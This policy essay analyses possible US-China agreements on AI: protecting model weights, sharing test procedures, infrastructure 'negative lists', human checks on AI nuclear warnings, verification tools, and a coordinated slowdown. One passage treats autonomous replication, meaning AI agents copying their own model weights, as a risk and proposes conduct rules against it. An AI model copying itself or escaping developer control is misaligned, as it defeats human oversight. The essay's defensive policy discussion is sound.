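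The most promising subjects are the exchange of testing procedures and the prevention of model theft by non-state actors. Companies already try to protect their model files from thieves, so an agreement would only involve doing this better. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting these files, which would not require companies to disclose their own defences. Countries have similarly written international standards for encryption equipment while keeping their own systems secret. The United States and China have also agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, so there is a precedent for a joint effort against technically skilled criminals.

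Open-weight models make the subject much harder. Criminals can download them without having to steal them, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. A rule against releasing dangerous open models would therefore hurt China more than the United States. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, so Beijing would probably suspect a commercial motive behind such a rule. But Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models last summer. If they adopt such curbs for their own reasons, the two countries could compare rules without either having to concede to the other.

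**Testing** also includes some information that would reveal more than the rest if shared. When Bessent speaks of exchanging "best practices", he may mean procedures, such as when to test a model, who checks the results and what happens if the model fails. Bucknall and colleagues would count most of these as protocols. A shared set of test questions about biological weapons would be an evaluation and would reveal much more. Officials could start with tests in several languages, where each side needs the other's knowledge. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Chinese, and the Chinese company Baichuan has acknowledged that its models may not fully account for biases outside China.

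The two sides would still have to agree on what the tests are for. CAICT and the American government's testing centre could meet now, but they might find that CAICT tests mainly for illegal content and the American centre mainly for threats to national security. Having engineers compare actual tests would be useful, because it may show less overlap than Siddiqui and colleagues found.

For **critical infrastructure**, Xiao proposes that the two governments identify protected categories and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Another general promise would add little. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included both countries already agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. But in February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered American energy,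 water and transport networks to prepare for attacks in a future crisis. China denied it.

A short list of targets that both sides agreed not to attack would be more credible than a long one. Military planners on both sides may want to be able to cut off an enemy's electricity, but they have far less reason to want hospitals or international payment systems to fail. The US Treasury would also be a natural sponsor for an agreement on finance. In May it was working with the 11 largest US banks to fix their software weaknesses and planned to do the same with smaller ones, according to Lawder. Bessent could offer to compare this programme with a Chinese one without involving the Pentagon, as long as neither side disclosed unfixed flaws.

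An extension of the **nuclear pledge** would have to allow AI in warning systems, because both countries want faster and more accurate warnings. Neither government's text of the Lima statement contains a commitment to "avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems", although Bucknall and colleagues describe the statement as an agreement to do so. A realistic addition would require a person to compare any AI warning of attack with evidence from a separate system before leaders act on it. This would reduce but not eliminate the danger Xiao fears, that another country could mistake a false warning or a misclassified signal for hostile behaviour.

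The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen could be a setting for negotiating a rule on confirming warnings. Wang Yi said afterwards that the three countries would keep working together below the level of leaders, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue has no timetable. China has always refused to negotiate reductions with the two larger nuclear powers because its arsenal is much smaller, but this rule would not limit anyone's weapons. The drawback is that Russia would have to agree too.

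Scientists could start developing **verification tools** even if their governments don't yet want a limit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, among other things, methods for proving that an audit's results are accurate or that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. To reduce the risk that a partner secretly builds in a way to fake compliance, they propose publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. Tools built into chips are harder to develop jointly, because their designers may need to know how the hardware works.

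Watermarks and other labels that identify AI-generated content may be the easiest place to start. Siddiqui and colleagues found significant overlap on the need for them, Bucknall and colleagues include them among verification methods, and Xiao wants the two countries' labels to be compatible. Companies that sell in both markets also have a commercial reason to want one standard. But a tool that recognises a fake video would not help an inspector count chips, so success with labels would be little evidence that a limit on AI training could be verified.

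**Autonomous replication** worried American institutions much more than Chinese ones in the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected. Chinese laboratories have since run their own tests, and the two sides are probably closer now. Governments could avoid some of the arguments over where to draw a red line by regulating developers' conduct instead of models' abilities. For example, each could require its companies to prevent agents from accessing the model weights they run on, and to allow self-copying experiments only on closed networks. Measures that stop thieves from taking the weights would also make it harder for a model to copy them, so one security standard could serve both purposes, though it would do nothing about open models.

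### A coordinated slowdown

In a coordinated slowdown, both governments would temporarily hold back their countries' most capable models, for example by pausing the largest training runs or limiting how quickly they grow. This would give developers more time to test models and repair safeguards, and governments more time to prepare for the effects. Amodei asked for a slower pace and international cooperation in September, and Khanna asked Chinese companies to slow down together with American ones. Neither government has published a proposal.

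A joint slowdown in AI development would be difficult to agree on. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States, as McGuire estimates, and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed for a year.

| Who complies | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 8 months' worth |
| Only the United States | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 2 months' worth |
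| Only China | 12 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 14 months' worth |

If China were eight months behind the United States and both agreed to develop AI at half speed, a year of undetected Chinese cheating would remove three quarters of the American lead. Beijing would not like a slowdown that both sides honored either, because China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach today's American level. This example assumes that the two countries develop AI independently. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so an American slowdown might hold China back somewhat even if Beijing ignored the agreement.

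Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press. After the Shenzhen summit, The Epoch Times reported, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A slowdown would be hard to reconcile with that condition, or with his opposition to global rules at the APEC summit.

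The documents offer little basis for an agreement to slow AI development. A slowdown would most likely use input controls, and Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap on that subject. A slowdown would also need inspections that neither government currently accepts, and American companies would have to obey it while competing with each other. They might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to delay their products.

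Smaller versions are more practical. Both governments could require a fixed testing period, perhaps 60 days, between the end of training and a model's release. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, though they usually have to take its word for when training ended. The rule would not slow the most secret work, because companies could still use the model internally.

Alternatively, the governments could agree in advance to suspend a particular kind of AI system after a serious accident until engineers understood the cause. Both countries have grounded aircraft after accidents without needing a treaty to do so. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash, and the United States followed two days later. American airlines resumed flights in December 2020, but Chinese airlines did not until January 2023, and trade tensions made it hard to tell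 how much of the delay was about safety. An agreement on AI would therefore need to settle beforehand what evidence would end a suspension.

### Bessent's and Xiao's agendas

Bessent's agenda is more official because he leads the American side of the talks. Xiao works at a university centre and cannot commit Beijing to anything, but China has not published its own agenda.

In his November speech, The Straits Times reported, Bessent offered exchanges on testing models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, in addition to the incident channel. In May he had spoken only of non-state actors. In September he told reporters he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats".

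Xiao sorts possible subjects into three groups taken from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries.

- **Misuse by non-state actors.** She would begin with cyberattacks and biology, then add fraud, deepfakes and watermarks. The protected categories of infrastructure also belong here.
- **Malfunctions of advanced AI.** This covers test methods, what developers should test before release, incident reports and how to classify risks. She wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly.
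- **Effects on society.** She suggests protecting children and preparing workers and schools for AI.

Bessent and Xiao both want to keep dangerous AI from non-state actors and to compare tests before release, which are the subjects that do best in the four tests. Bessent has not said which American experts would do the comparing. Xiao's working group would fill that gap, but it would have to include both company staff and officials who can decide what they may share.

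Xiao's agenda is broader, but parts of it are easier to agree on. She thinks the effects on society may be the least politically sensitive group of subjects, and she is probably right. Protecting children passes the test of transfer and gives ministries in both countries something to do. However, neither country needs the other's help to protect its children from a chatbot, so an agreement on this would mainly show goodwill. A hospital in Chengdu, by contrast, cannot protect itself from American AI agents without some American cooperation.

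Xiao also says the main obstacles to work on misuse are political rather than technical. That fits watermarks and fraud quite well, but it is less convincing for critical infrastructure, where better relations would not stop either military from preparing to attack the other's networks.

Military decisions are the largest subject that Bessent proposes and Xiao does not, although she warns that an AI failure could start a military crisis. They are also the subject over which Bessent has the least authority. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to The Epoch Times. Hegseth's department would have to turn any understanding Bessent reached with China into orders, and the Chinese armed forces would have to do the same.

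The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit includes promises of an "action plan" for the whole relationship and more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times. If officials include AI in that plan, they could sensibly start with test procedures and security standards for model weights, because work on both could begin without a new law or access to secret models.

Neither Bessent nor Xiao proposes joint research on tools for verifying limits on AI, which is understandable because neither is asking for such limits yet. But researchers may need years to develop tools that both countries trust, and a later government that wanted a slowdown or a limit on replication would have to wait until the tools were ready.
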